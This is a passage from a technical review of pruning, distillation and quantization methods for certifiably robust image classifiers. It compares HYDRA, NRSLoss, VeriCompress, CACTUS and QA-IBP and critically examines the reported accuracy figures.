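2. Start each weight's score at the weight itself, divided by the largest absolute weight in its layer and multiplied by √(6/fan-in), where fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores on the robust loss. The forward pass uses only the weights with the k largest absolute scores, but the backward pass updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can come back.
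4. Keep the top k weights and delete the others.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights from their pre-trained values, again with the robust loss.

The second step made a large difference. In a test with adversarial training at 99% sparsity, the pruned network withstood attacks on 41.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than 37% with random starting scores and 34.1% with plain magnitude pruning.

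The certified results at ε = 2/255 are more mixed. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent for the larger of two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Of the two certified losses, CROWN-IBP uses IBP's intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward pass for the final margin, while MixTrain uses linear relaxations throughout.

| Weights removed | CROWN-IBP, magnitude | CROWN-IBP, HYDRA | MixTrain, magnitude | MixTrain, HYDRA |
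|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 45.5 | 58.0 / 45.5 | 63.8 / 47.7 | 63.8 / 47.7 |
| 90% | 58.9 / 46.9 | 59.1 / 47.0 | 63.3 / 47.1 | 65.7 / 49.6 |
| 95% | 57.2 / 46.1 | 57.8 / 46.2 | 50.6 / 39.3 | 60.2 / 45.3 |
| 99% | 42.9 / 34.6 | 47.7 / 39.4 | 30.0 / 25.8 | 42.7 / 35.3 |

Under CROWN-IBP, HYDRA is hardly better than magnitude pruning except at very high sparsity. Its lead in certified accuracy, averaged over both datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) and both network sizes, is 0.4 points at 90% and 95% sparsity and 5.4 points at 99%. *VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2022) observed that CROWN-IBP training drives many weights close to zero, to around 10⁻⁴⁰. This may explain the small lead, since almost any sensible pruning rule could then remove many weights without affecting the network. The choice of rule matters more under MixTrain, where HYDRA's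 average lead is 8.8 points.

At 99% sparsity, magnitude pruning left the smaller MixTrain network with 10.0% standard accuracy and 10.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that gives every image the same label would get the same figures, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. No perturbation can change such a network's prediction, so every image it classifies correctly also counts as certified.

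HYDRA clearly improved on the group's earlier work with magnitude pruning. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks pruned to a tenth of their size kept 85.0% of their certified accuracy on average. The larger networks in HYDRA's CROWN-IBP experiments lost none when pruned by the same factor.

Li and colleagues tried to repeat the comparison by running HYDRA's released code on SVHN with CROWN-IBP, and got the opposite result. At 90% sparsity, they measured 49.48% certified accuracy for magnitude pruning and 48.60% for HYDRA, whereas Sehwag's group had reported 48.5% for magnitude pruning and 48.9% for HYDRA. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between runs, which neither group reported. Chance is less likely to explain the reversal at 99% sparsity, where magnitude pruning also led in the rerun but HYDRA had led by 4.6 points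 on the same network in the original experiments.

### NRSLoss

Li and colleagues went back to magnitude pruning and changed the training instead, by penalising unstable neurons. They built on an older penalty called RS Loss. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, it is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

For an unstable neuron, l·u is negative, and the penalty approaches 1 as the interval widens. For a stable neuron, l·u is positive or zero, and the penalty falls towards −1. An interval from −2 to 2 has a penalty of 0.995, and one from 1 to 3 has a penalty of −0.999.

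The trouble comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned weight γ. Reducing γ to a tenth turns the interval from −2 to 2 into one from −0.2 to 0.2. The RS Loss drops from 0.995 to −0.74, although the neuron still crosses zero exactly as before. NRSLoss removes this shortcut by dividing by γ²:

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

In the example, the penalty now stays at 0.995 whatever γ is. Training also blocks the penalty's gradient from reaching γ, so batch normalisation can work as usual. For a given l and u, the penalty is larger when γ is small, so it acts mostly on channels that contribute little.

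The full procedure combines the penalty with repeated pruning:

1. Save the random initial weights.
2. Train for 200 epochs on the CROWN-IBP loss plus 0.01 times NRSLoss, raising ε gradually.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the convolutional weights that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values, which is called rewinding, and return to step 2.

After sixteen rounds, about 3% (0.8¹⁶) of the convolutional weights are left. Rewinding performed better than fine-tuning from the trained values, which tended to collapse by the third round.

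Li and colleagues verified the network from every round with β-CROWN and reported the best one for each method. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Training and pruning | Weights kept | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| HYDRA's scores | 11% | 60.5% | 48.3% |
| Magnitude pruning with RS Loss | 13% | 58.6% | 46.3% |
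| Magnitude pruning with NRSLoss | 21% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

Of the 8.2-point gain in certified accuracy, 7.1 points came with plain magnitude pruning. NRSLoss added 1.1 points, about two images in a test set of 200. Making neurons more stable helps only if the network can still learn the task. RS Loss reduced instability, measured as the sum of −l·u over all neurons, more than NRSLoss did, but certified accuracy was 3.8 points lower than with no penalty.

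### Does pruning improve certified robustness?

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that pruning can generally improve certified robustness. The gain also appeared with a second certified training method, FastIBP, where the dense network reached 43.5% certified accuracy and the best pruned network reached 54.0%. At ε = 8/255 the gain was smaller, from 29.3% to 31.5%.

Choosing the best sparsity probably inflates these numbers. With 200 images, the sampling error on a single certified accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, and Li and colleagues picked the best of many sparsities on the same images they used for the final figures. Averaging over five training runs reduces the noise from training but not the sampling error, since all five runs used the same test images. They also tried choosing the best sparsity separately for each run, which raised certified accuracy by between 0.2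 and 2.3 points and gives some idea of how much selection can add. Selection can't account for the whole gain, because pruned networks beat the dense one at almost every sparsity tested.

The weakness of the dense network probably matters more. Its 54.1% standard and 43.0% certified accuracy are low for this setting. The dense IBP network in Müller and colleagues' comparison reached 66.84% and 52.85%, both higher than the best pruned CROWN-IBP network achieved. The best pruned FastIBP network, at 64.0% and 54.0%, had about one point more certified accuracy than Müller's dense network but lower standard accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks in the literature do better, and explain that theirs was the largest β-CROWN could verify in 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. Kaulen and colleagues found that poor tuning held back older IBP results, so another possible explanation is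 that pruning partly made up for a training recipe that did not suit the dense network.

Other studies give limited support to the claim that pruning generally improves certified accuracy. HYDRA's larger CROWN-IBP network gained 1.5 points at 90% sparsity, but every compressed network in VeriCompress had lower certified accuracy than its dense counterpart. Pruning can therefore help, but a developer can't count on it, especially if the dense network is already well trained.

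Li and colleagues also call their best pruned networks "certified lottery tickets", after the lottery ticket hypothesis that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same initial values. A certified ticket must match both the standard and certified accuracy of the full network. At ε = 2/255, every pruning method in the table above produced one. At 8/255, the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The dense network had 36.1% standard accuracy, and only magnitude pruning with NRSLoss reached that, at 39.0%. The other methods fell 0.2 to 2.6 points short. In the journal version, Li and colleagues write more cautiously of the "possible existence" of such tickets.

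In related earlier work, Sehwag and colleagues froze the weights of a network trained against attacks and used HYDRA's scores to select half of them under a randomized smoothing loss, without any retraining. The selected half had 63.6% certified accuracy by smoothing, compared with 61.1% for a dense network trained for smoothing from the start. Even in a network with ordinary training, the selected half reached 53.0%, so choosing which weights to keep can evidently provide much of the certified accuracy that training them would.

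### Replacing unstable neurons with straight lines

Deleting an unstable neuron makes verification easier but also removes the neuron's contribution to the network. *Linearity Grafting* (2022) keeps some of that contribution by replacing unimportant ReLUs with linear functions, γx + ω, whose slope and intercept are then learned. (This γ is unrelated to the one in batch normalisation.) The verifier doesn't need to relax or split a linear function. Pruning the neuron is the special case where γ and ω are both zero.

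Han and Kim extended the idea in 2025. They score each neuron by the width of its interval times the largest weight that connects it to a selected neuron in the next layer, so a wide interval counts for little if later layers barely use it. From the 80% of neurons that are most often unstable, they replace the top 15% by this score in each layer, then fine-tune with ordinary adversarial training. They report better certified robustness even without a certified loss. Grafting doesn't shrink the network as pruning does, so it is an alternative to NRSLoss for easing verification, not a way to save memory.

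### FaShapley

To decide which weights matter, *FaShapley* (Kang, Li and Li, 2023) starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds, on average, to every possible smaller team. For a network, a weight's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to every possible subset of the other weights. Computing this exactly is infeasible because N weights have 2ᴺ subsets.

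FaShapley approximates it with the product of the weight and its gradient, |w · ∂L/∂w|, because, to first order, setting w to zero changes the loss L by −w · ∂L/∂w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02. FaShapley would therefore remove the larger weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one. As Kaur and colleagues describe it, the method otherwise follows HYDRA's three phases of pre-training, scoring and fine-tuning, but it ranks weights across the whole network instead of removing the same share from every layer.

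In the two-neuron network, with the IBP loss at (1, 1), the scores of the weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2 are in the proportions 0.70, 0.21, 0.78 and 0.14. The weight 0.6 now ranks above 1.0 because IBP's worst case multiplies 0.6 by 1.3 and 1.0 by only 0.7. But 0.6 raises the wrong class's output, so removing it would increase the guaranteed margin at this input from 0.27 to 0.91. The score doesn't show this because it is an absolute value. This matters less over a whole training set, since inputs from the second class need the same weight.

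FaShapley gave higher certified accuracy than HYDRA when pruning whole channels and neurons, but accuracy fell sharply with both methods at small sizes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a seven-layer network pruned to 20% of its parameters had 43.9% certified accuracy with FaShapley and 39.8% with HYDRA. At 10% of its parameters, it had 14.2% with FaShapley and 10.0% with HYDRA.

### VeriCompress

HYDRA and FaShapley both need a trained dense network to start from. VeriCompress does without one, which also shortens training, by growing and cutting a sparse network as it learns. The user supplies a large architecture, called the backbone, and a limit on the number of parameters:

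1. Initialise the backbone at random and switch off enough kernels and neurons, chosen at random, to meet the limit. All the parameters of a switched-off unit are zero.
2. Train on the CROWN-IBP loss while raising ε gradually. Units that are off still receive gradients, so an update can give them non-zero weights and bring them back, even if the network temporarily exceeds its limit.
3. At fixed intervals, rank the units in each layer by the ℓ2 norm of their weights and switch off the weakest until the network meets the limit again.
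4. After the last epoch, delete the units that are off. What remains is a smaller dense network that needs no special hardware.

Units are ranked only within their own layer because units in different layers have different numbers of weights, so their norms are not comparable. Kaur and colleagues add no separate sparsity penalty because CROWN-IBP already pushes many weights towards zero.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the dense seven-layer network had 66.3% standard and 47.0% certified accuracy. VeriCompress kept 59.1% and 44.9% with 20% of the parameters, and 55.1% and 43.8% with 10%. At the smaller size, certified accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but standard accuracy fell by 11.2. Other architectures tolerated less pruning. A ResNeXt network's certified accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.5% with 20% of the parameters, then dropped to 37.2% with 10%. On a pedestrian detection dataset, certified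 accuracy went from 36.5% to 33.6% with 40% of the parameters and to 24.2% with 30%.

Kaur and colleagues report certified accuracy that is on average 9.8 points higher than the better of HYDRA and FaShapley. They could not reproduce FaShapley's results with the code provided, so they copied the figures for both methods from the FaShapley paper. The datasets, architectures and sizes match, but tuning and training schedules may not. The average also depends heavily on cases where the older methods' accuracy had collapsed. The largest lead, 29.6 points, is over FaShapley's 14.2% with 10% of the parameters remaining, and the median lead across the eight comparisons is about 5.6 points.

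### Distillation into a smaller network

Another way to reach a chosen size is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". In *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues (2022) ask whether a student can match its teacher's certified robustness. They present their workshop paper as the first to study compression and certifiable robustness together, although HYDRA had combined the two in 2020.

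A proof about the teacher network doesn't carry over to a student distilled from it. Matching the teacher's scores on training images doesn't limit what the student does elsewhere in the region around each image, and the student may have many more unstable neurons than the teacher. The student needs its own certificate, and it probably has to be trained with a certified loss to make getting one likely.

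### Why the figures are hard to compare

The three main studies all report results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, yet their figures do not form a ranking.

| Method | Dense network, standard / certified | Compressed network, standard / certified | Share kept | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.0% / 45.5% | 59.1% / 47.0% | 10% of weights | CROWN-IBP |
| NRSLoss | 54.1% / 43.0% | 62.2% / 51.2% | 21% of convolutional weights | β-CROWN, 200 images |
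| VeriCompress | 66.3% / 47.0% | 55.1% / 43.8% | 10% of parameters, in whole units | IBP |

The choice of verifier alone can change a result by several points. Li and colleagues ran three verifiers on their magnitude-pruned networks and certified 43.6% of images with CROWN, 47.2% with IBP and 50.1% with β-CROWN. For the networks trained with NRSLoss, the figures were 43.4%, 47.3% and 51.2%. NRSLoss therefore helped only under β-CROWN, which is plausible for a penalty meant to help branch and bound. A study using IBP would have missed the benefit. VeriCompress's networks might also gain several points under a stronger verifier.

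What is missing above all is a small dense network, trained from scratch with the same certified loss and the same effort. Without one, nobody can tell whether starting large and pruning was worth the trouble. Sehwag and colleagues made this comparison for adversarial training, and pruning won: at 99% sparsity, the HYDRA network withstood attacks on 41.7% of images and a compact network trained from scratch on 24.6%. The VeriCompress results point the other way for certified training. The seven-layer network cut to 10% has about 1.6 million parameters, with 55.1% standard and 43.8% certified accuracy. The same study's dense four-layer network has 0.215 million parameters and reaches 54.3% and 42.9%. A network with about a seventh of the parameters thus comes within a point on both measures, which is less than the reported error of about 1.2 points on each of the pruned network's figures.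 (Parameter counts are not running times, and a convolutional network with few parameters can still be slow.)

A fair test would start every method from the same dense network, choose the sparsity on separate images, run one strong verifier on all the results, and include a small dense network the same size as the pruned ones. As recently as October 2025, Han and Kim wrote that pruning for certified robustness "has not been broadly explored". The closest thing to a retest is by Xu and Singh, who needed baselines for their own method and reran HYDRA and NRSLoss from a common SABR-trained network. They call this a best-effort reproduction.

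## Training one network for many pruning levels

HYDRA, NRSLoss, FaShapley and VeriCompress each produce a network of one size. A device whose spare memory or battery power varies may need several sizes, and a separate training run for each is expensive. In June 2025, Xu and Singh proposed CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets), which trains a single set of weights to stay accurate and certifiable when a simple rule prunes it to any of a range of sparsities, with no retraining afterwards. (A variant for quantization replaces pruning with small harmful changes to the weights.)

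### The precedent in ordinary training

*CrAM* (Peste, Vladu and colleagues, 2022) already trains one network for many pruning levels, though without certificates. At each training step, it picks a random sparsity, prunes a slightly altered copy of the current weights to that sparsity, and updates the weights with the sum of the gradients from the dense network and the pruned copy. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet reached 77.3% accuracy when dense, 75.8% after 80% of its weights were removed in one step, and 74.7% after 90% were removed. WoodFisher, which prepares a separate network for each sparsity, reached 76.7% at 80% sparsity and 75.3% at 90%, so sharing one set of weights lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point at each level.

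The "slightly altered copy" is the current weights moved a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If that step is zero, the update has the same form as the CACTUS update, apart from a constant factor. CACTUS is therefore close to CrAM with a certified loss instead of the ordinary one.

### The ideal objective

Xu and Singh start from an objective that they cannot compute. Let θ be the weights, δ a sparsity below some maximum, and Ψ_δ the set of all masks that remove a share δ of the weights. The ideal θ minimises

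average over δ of { min over ψ in Ψ_δ of E [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ℓ(f(x′; θ ⊙ ψ), y) ] },

where E is the average over training pairs (x, y), f(x′; θ ⊙ ψ) holds the scores of the network with mask ψ, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss.

From the inside out, the formula takes the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most, averages the resulting loss over the data, picks the mask with the lowest average at each sparsity, and averages these lowest values over sparsities. Each sparsity is therefore scored by its best pruned network.

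At 25% sparsity, the two-neuron network has four possible masks. Averaged over the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1.5), the worst-case loss is 0.63 with the weight −0.2 removed, 0.67 with either 1.0 or 0.3 removed, and 0.72 with 0.6 removed. The ideal objective uses only the lowest of these losses, 0.63. Even with that mask, the network is vulnerable to attack on the second input, where the worst margin is −0.16. A low value of the objective therefore means that at least one mask at each level does fairly well on average, but it does not guarantee robustness on any particular input.

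Training against the worst mask instead would not work, because at any useful sparsity some mask removes the whole last layer and makes the output constant. In the CIFAR-10 network used in these experiments, that layer has only 5,120 of about 17 million weights. The sensible strict version would minimise the largest loss among the networks that someone may actually deploy. Xu and Singh don't try this, though it would suit a developer whose customers choose the sparsity.

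### The loss that CACTUS minimises

The number of masks is astronomically large, so Xu and Singh replace the search with a small compression set C, which contains the full network and one or more pruned versions of it. The loss for a training example is

L = (1/|C|) · Σ over g in C of [ λ · ℓ_std(g) + (1 − λ) · ℓ_SABR(g) ],

where ℓ_std is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed input and ℓ_SABR is the worst-case loss over SABR's small box. A fixed pruning rule now supplies the mask, so nothing searches for the best one. The rule's mask can only do as well as the best mask at the same sparsity or worse, which makes this a pessimistic stand-in for the ideal objective at each level that the set includes. Levels outside the set contribute nothing.

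With SABR, the loss is not an over-approximation of the worst case, though Xu and Singh describe it as one. They acknowledge the exception when they introduce SABR's loss. Even a true upper bound would only cover the training images, so every pruned version of the weights CACTUS produces still has to go through a verifier. In the main experiments, Xu and Singh run α,β-CROWN on the pruned networks.

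### One training step

In the main pruning experiments the compression set has two members, the full network and one pruned copy. Each batch goes as follows:

1. Draw a sparsity at random.
2. Rank all the current weights by magnitude across the whole network and build the mask that removes the smallest.
3. Compute the standard loss and the SABR loss for the full network and for the masked one.
4. Average the results and send the gradients back to the shared weights.
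5. Update the weights and discard the mask.

Weights kept by the mask receive gradients from both the full and the pruned network. Masked weights receive gradients only from the full network, but they keep their values and can return to the pruned network later.

Take the two-neuron network again, with the input (1, 1), the IBP loss alone and a sparsity of 25%. The mask removes −0.2. One gradient step of size 1 turns the weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2 into 1.32, 0.62, 0.01 and −0.35. The masked weight has grown, driven by the full network alone, while the weight that began at 0.6 has nearly vanished because it raises the wrong class's score. For the next batch the mask would therefore remove that weight and restore the other. If the mask had stayed as it was at the start, the training would have gone on protecting the wrong pruned network. (With inputs from the second class in the batch,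 the 0.6 would not shrink so far.)

Anyone reimplementing CACTUS has to settle two details. The printed algorithm updates the weights inside the loop over the compression set, so the first network's loss would count again in the second update. The accompanying text has a single update after all the losses, which is surely what Xu and Singh intend. The schedule for λ is harder to resolve. Training uses only the standard loss for 250 batches, and then λ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the next 250. But λ multiplies the standard loss in the formula, so this schedule would jump to a purely certified loss and then move back towards the standard one. In the schedule, λ probably stands for the certified share, which would make the final mix 75% certified rather than the 25% that the formula gives.

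The warm-up is also short. Its 500 batches of 32 images cover about a third of one pass through CIFAR-10, and training lasts 100 passes. Li and colleagues spent about 70 passes raising ε to its final value.

### Which pruned networks to train on

Xu and Singh tried several compression sets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives results after ranking the weights separately in each layer and removing 70% of them.

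| Pruned networks trained alongside the full one | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random sparsity from 25% to 75% | 51.94% | 32.46% |
| Three, at random sparsities from 25% to 75% | 51.63% | 33.21% |
| Three, at 25%, 50% and 75% | 51.31% | 32.10% |
| Five, evenly spaced from 15% to 75% | 51.89% | 32.51% |
| Sparsity rising from 25% to 75% during training | 51.67% | 32.34% |

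The certified figures differ by at most 1.1 points, about the same as the standard deviation that Xu and Singh report for the first row. They chose the first option because it takes the least compute, and these results give no reason to prefer another.

The highest sparsity used in training probably matters more than the number of levels. Peste and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on a question-answering test. A version trained for 50% sparsity scored 88.3 after pruning to 50%, but only 25.3 after pruning to 70%. A version trained on several levels still scored 86.8 at 70%. A compression set should therefore extend at least to the highest sparsity in the specification. Training for a single level did give slightly better results at that level. At 80% sparsity, a version trained for exactly that level scored 84.7, compared with 82.5 for the multi-level version.

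### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Xu and Singh trained with global unstructured pruning but tested with two other rules, global structured and local unstructured pruning. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The SABR networks were not prepared for pruning or retrained after it.

| Dataset, ε | Sparsity | SABR, structured | CACTUS, structured | SABR, unstructured | CACTUS, unstructured | HYDRA, rerun | NRSLoss, rerun |
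|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 50% | 95.09 | 97.16 | 93.88 | 95.39 | 97.21 | 97.82 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 70% | 95.73 | 96.02 | 87.68 | 95.61 | 95.14 | 96.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50% | 87.14 | 93.15 | 85.52 | 92.52 | 91.76 | 90.25 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 70% | 86.61 | 91.87 | 80.35 | 90.26 | 88.25 | 90.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50% | 56.87 | 62.57 | 58.08 | 63.16 | 62.16 | 61.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70% | 54.92 | 61.63 | 57.27 | 64.74 | 61.29 | 61.88 |
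| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 33.62 | 34.25 | 34.52 | 34.74 | 31.27 | 30.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70% | 22.38 | 30.41 | 31.73 | 32.46 | 26.31 | 30.56 |

CACTUS has higher certified accuracy than SABR in all sixteen comparisons, by an average of 4.7 points, but the gain varies widely. At ε = 8/255 and 70% sparsity, CACTUS raised certified accuracy from 22.38% to 30.41% with structured pruning, but only from 31.73% to 32.46% with local unstructured pruning.

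The smaller gain, 0.73 points, could easily be chance. Xu and Singh report standard deviations over three runs of 1.24 points for SABR and 1.08 for CACTUS in that setting, so the standard error of the difference is √((1.24² + 1.08²)/3), or about 0.95 points, which is larger than the gain. At 50% sparsity the gain is only 0.22 points, with similar deviations. Xu and Singh conclude that the improvements "are not due to random variance", but their deviations don't support that for certified accuracy. The evidence is stronger for standard accuracy, which improves by 1.98 points at 70% sparsity with a standard error of about 0.83.

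They give no deviations for structured pruning or for ε = 2/255. If runs in those settings varied by similar amounts, chance could not plausibly explain the gains of 5 to 8 points. The evidence that CACTUS helps is therefore much stronger there than for unstructured pruning at ε = 8/255.

Xu and Singh trained with global unstructured pruning but publish no certified accuracy under it, so readers cannot compare performance under that rule with performance under the others. The layer sizes suggest that the difference could be large. By the dimensions in the appendix, about 98% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights are in one fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs per neuron, and layers with many inputs usually have small weights. Global pruning at up to 75% could therefore remove weights almost only from this layer, whereas local pruning at 70% removes 70% of the weights in each convolution.

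### The comparison with HYDRA and NRSLoss

According to Xu and Singh, CACTUS has the best standard and certified accuracy at every pruning level except on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 70% sparsity, where NRSLoss has 96.21% certified accuracy and CACTUS has 96.02%. Their table contains other exceptions, such as MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 50% sparsity, where NRSLoss (97.82%) and HYDRA (97.21%) are both ahead of CACTUS (97.16% at best).

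Those are the only two such cases if we take the better result from CACTUS's two pruning rules. If we count each rule separately, NRSLoss has higher certified accuracy than CACTUS in seven of sixteen comparisons, including the prominent result at 8/255, where NRSLoss reaches 30.56% and CACTUS with structured pruning reaches 30.41%. The fairest comparison is with CACTUS's unstructured pruning, because structured pruning is harder and the main version of NRSLoss pruned single weights. NRSLoss has higher certified accuracy in three of those eight cases, all three on MNIST. CACTUS has the highest standard accuracy of the three methods throughout.

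How much these results show about HYDRA and NRSLoss depends on the reruns, which started both methods from a SABR-trained network. That is natural for HYDRA, but NRSLoss rewinds the weights to their initial values after each round of pruning, so a pretrained network has no obvious place in it. Xu and Singh say they used the settings in the original papers but do not explain how they adapted the rewinding.

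The unpruned results suggest that something went wrong in the reruns. At 8/255, the SABR network has 52.38% standard and 35.13% certified accuracy. Without pruning, HYDRA has 45.38% and 29.12%, and NRSLoss has 50.25% and 30.44%. If both methods started from that SABR network, their further training lowered certified accuracy by 5 to 6 points before any weights were pruned.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, pruning did not reduce NRSLoss's certified accuracy, which was 30.44% with all the weights and 30.56% at 70% sparsity. CACTUS fell from 34.76% to 32.46% under local unstructured pruning, so its lead over NRSLoss comes from its higher certified accuracy before pruning. The comparison puts CACTUS at a disadvantage because it uses one set of weights for all sparsities, while NRSLoss can fit its weights to each one.

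### The baseline that would settle the matter

The SABR network's weights were not adjusted for pruning, either before or after it, so the experiment shows only that preparing for pruning works better than doing nothing. A more useful comparison would be with the usual remedy, which is to prune a SABR network to the chosen sparsity, fine-tune the remaining weights with the SABR loss, and verify the result.

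Two results suggest that this baseline would do well. Li and colleagues raised certified accuracy using magnitude pruning with certified retraining, although they began with a weak dense network. Retraining also helps networks that were already prepared for pruning. Peste and colleagues pruned 80% of the weights in a multi-level BERT model with a stronger pruning rule and raised its score from 84.9 to 87.4 with at most two further passes through the data. For a developer who needs only one sparsity, a fine-tuned SABR network may well match or beat CACTUS. CACTUS would still be useful on a device that has to switch between pruning levels, since it stores only one set of weights.

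Part of what SABR loses to pruning might be recoverable without retraining. CNN7 uses batch normalisation, which in a finished network subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. Pruning changes the signal but not these stored values. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and pruning halves both. The stored values now map the channel to a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If its learned scale is 1 and its shift is 0, the next ReLU sets nearly 98% of a normally distributed signal to zero. Peste and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the stored values from 1,000 training images after pruning, which changes no weights and takes very little time. Xu and Singh mention no such correction. If they made none, the drop from 35.13% to 22.38% under structured pruning may partly reflect outdated statistics.

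A complete test would need at least these networks, all verified in the same way:

- SABR, pruned, with the batch normalisation statistics recomputed
- SABR, pruned and then fine-tuned with the SABR loss, separately for each sparsity
- SABR, fine-tuned for a few passes with randomly pruned copies, as a cheap version of CACTUS
- SABR trained for longer, to match the extra computation that CACTUS uses
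- CACTUS, tested under the pruning rule it trained with

The third might save most of the training compute. Peste and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50 for ten passes through ImageNet. The network kept 73.5% accuracy at 80% sparsity with their multi-level method, compared with 53.1% after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length. They also gave their dense ImageNet baseline twice as many passes, to match the compute their method used.

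The dense baseline also needs careful tuning. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found, as Kaulen and colleagues did, that fair tuning shrinks the lead of recent methods over older ones. Almost every method retuned in *CTBench* beat its published results, so better tuning could remove a gain of a point or less over SABR's published level. The CACTUS experiments also omit Kaur and colleagues' VeriCompress, which trains a small network from scratch.

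### Irregularities in the reported figures

Several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with each other or with the descriptions of the experiments.

For SABR on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with structured pruning to 70%, Xu and Singh report 94.85% standard accuracy and 95.73% certified accuracy. This result is impossible as reported, because certified accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy on the same test images.

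Other figures recur where different experiments should have produced different results:

- SABR's pair of 32.45% standard and 18.67% certified accuracy appears for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with 90% of the weights removed, and again for an unpruned network on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, at ε = 4/255.
- On MNIST, the four standard accuracies of the pruned CACTUS networks (98.73%, 98.75%, 97.96% and 97.83%) are the same at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, although ε is part of the training loss and the unpruned networks differ.
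- At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CACTUS's gain in certified accuracy over SABR is exactly 2.78 points at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. It is also 2.78 points at 8/255 and 99%.
- In the table on the size of the compression set, SABR's results for no pruning and for 50% are the ones that the main table lists for 50% and 70% under local unstructured pruning. The new table's 70% entry is 28.89% certified accuracy, where the main table has 31.73%.

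The last discrepancy changes a conclusion, because at 70% sparsity CACTUS leads by 0.73 points when compared with the main table's figure and by 3.57 points when compared with the other one.

The unpruned SABR results raise a similar problem. Xu and Singh describe their figures as averages over three runs, certified with α,β-CROWN. In three of the four settings, these averages match, to two decimal places, the results Müller and colleagues had published using another verifier, MN-BaB. In the fourth, they are within 0.03 points. Yet the reported standard deviations at 8/255 are 0.82 points for standard accuracy and 0.94 for certified accuracy.

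Xu and Singh variously describe the training sparsities as a random choice among 25%, 50% and 75%, any value from 25% to 75%, and any value from 20% to 80%. They report identical CACTUS results with all three descriptions.

These problems don't show that the method fails, but they make the size of the gains uncertain, even for gains that would be too large to be chance if the numbers were sound. The figures come from the first version of the preprint, which has no link to code, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed version or independent replication. However, Müller and colleagues released SABR's code and their trained networks, so one could check half of the main comparison without training anything, by pruning those networks, recomputing the batch normalisation statistics and running α,β-CROWN.

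## Training for quantization

Pruning leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so gradients pass easily through a mask. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, and rounding has no useful gradient because a small change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. Two certified training methods handle this differently. QA-IBP (quantization-aware interval bound propagation), which Lechner and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes its bounds on the integer network that will be deployed. CACTUS leaves rounding out of training and prepares the network for harmful changes to its weights, such as rounding errors.

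### Intervals through integer arithmetic

QA-IBP passes an interval through the actual operations of an integer layer, whose scale factor is M:

1. Compute the centre Wμ + b and the half-width |W|r, as in ordinary IBP but with integer weights.
2. Multiply both ends of the interval by M and round each of them down.
3. Clip both ends to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1, where N is the number of bits.

Rounding down and clipping are non-decreasing functions, so applying them to the ends of the input interval gives the ends of the output interval. Clipping at zero also acts as the ReLU.

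Suppose the earlier two-neuron network stores its weights in steps of 1/64 and its inputs and outputs in steps of 1/16. The weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2 become the integers 64, 19, 38 and −13. Each input ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, which becomes 11 to 21 after rounding to steps of 1/16, with centre 16 and half-width 5.

The sum for y1 has centre (64 + 19) × 16 = 1,328 and half-width (64 + 19) × 5 = 415, so it lies between 913 and 1,743. Multiplying by M = 1/64 gives 14.27 to 27.23, and rounding down gives 14 to 27. The sum for y2 lies between 145 and 655, which becomes 2 to 10. No value exceeds the 8-bit limit of 255, so clipping has no effect. The margin is at least 14 − 10 = 4 steps of 1/16, or 0.25, so the integer network is certified at this input. IBP's bound for the floating-point network was 0.27.

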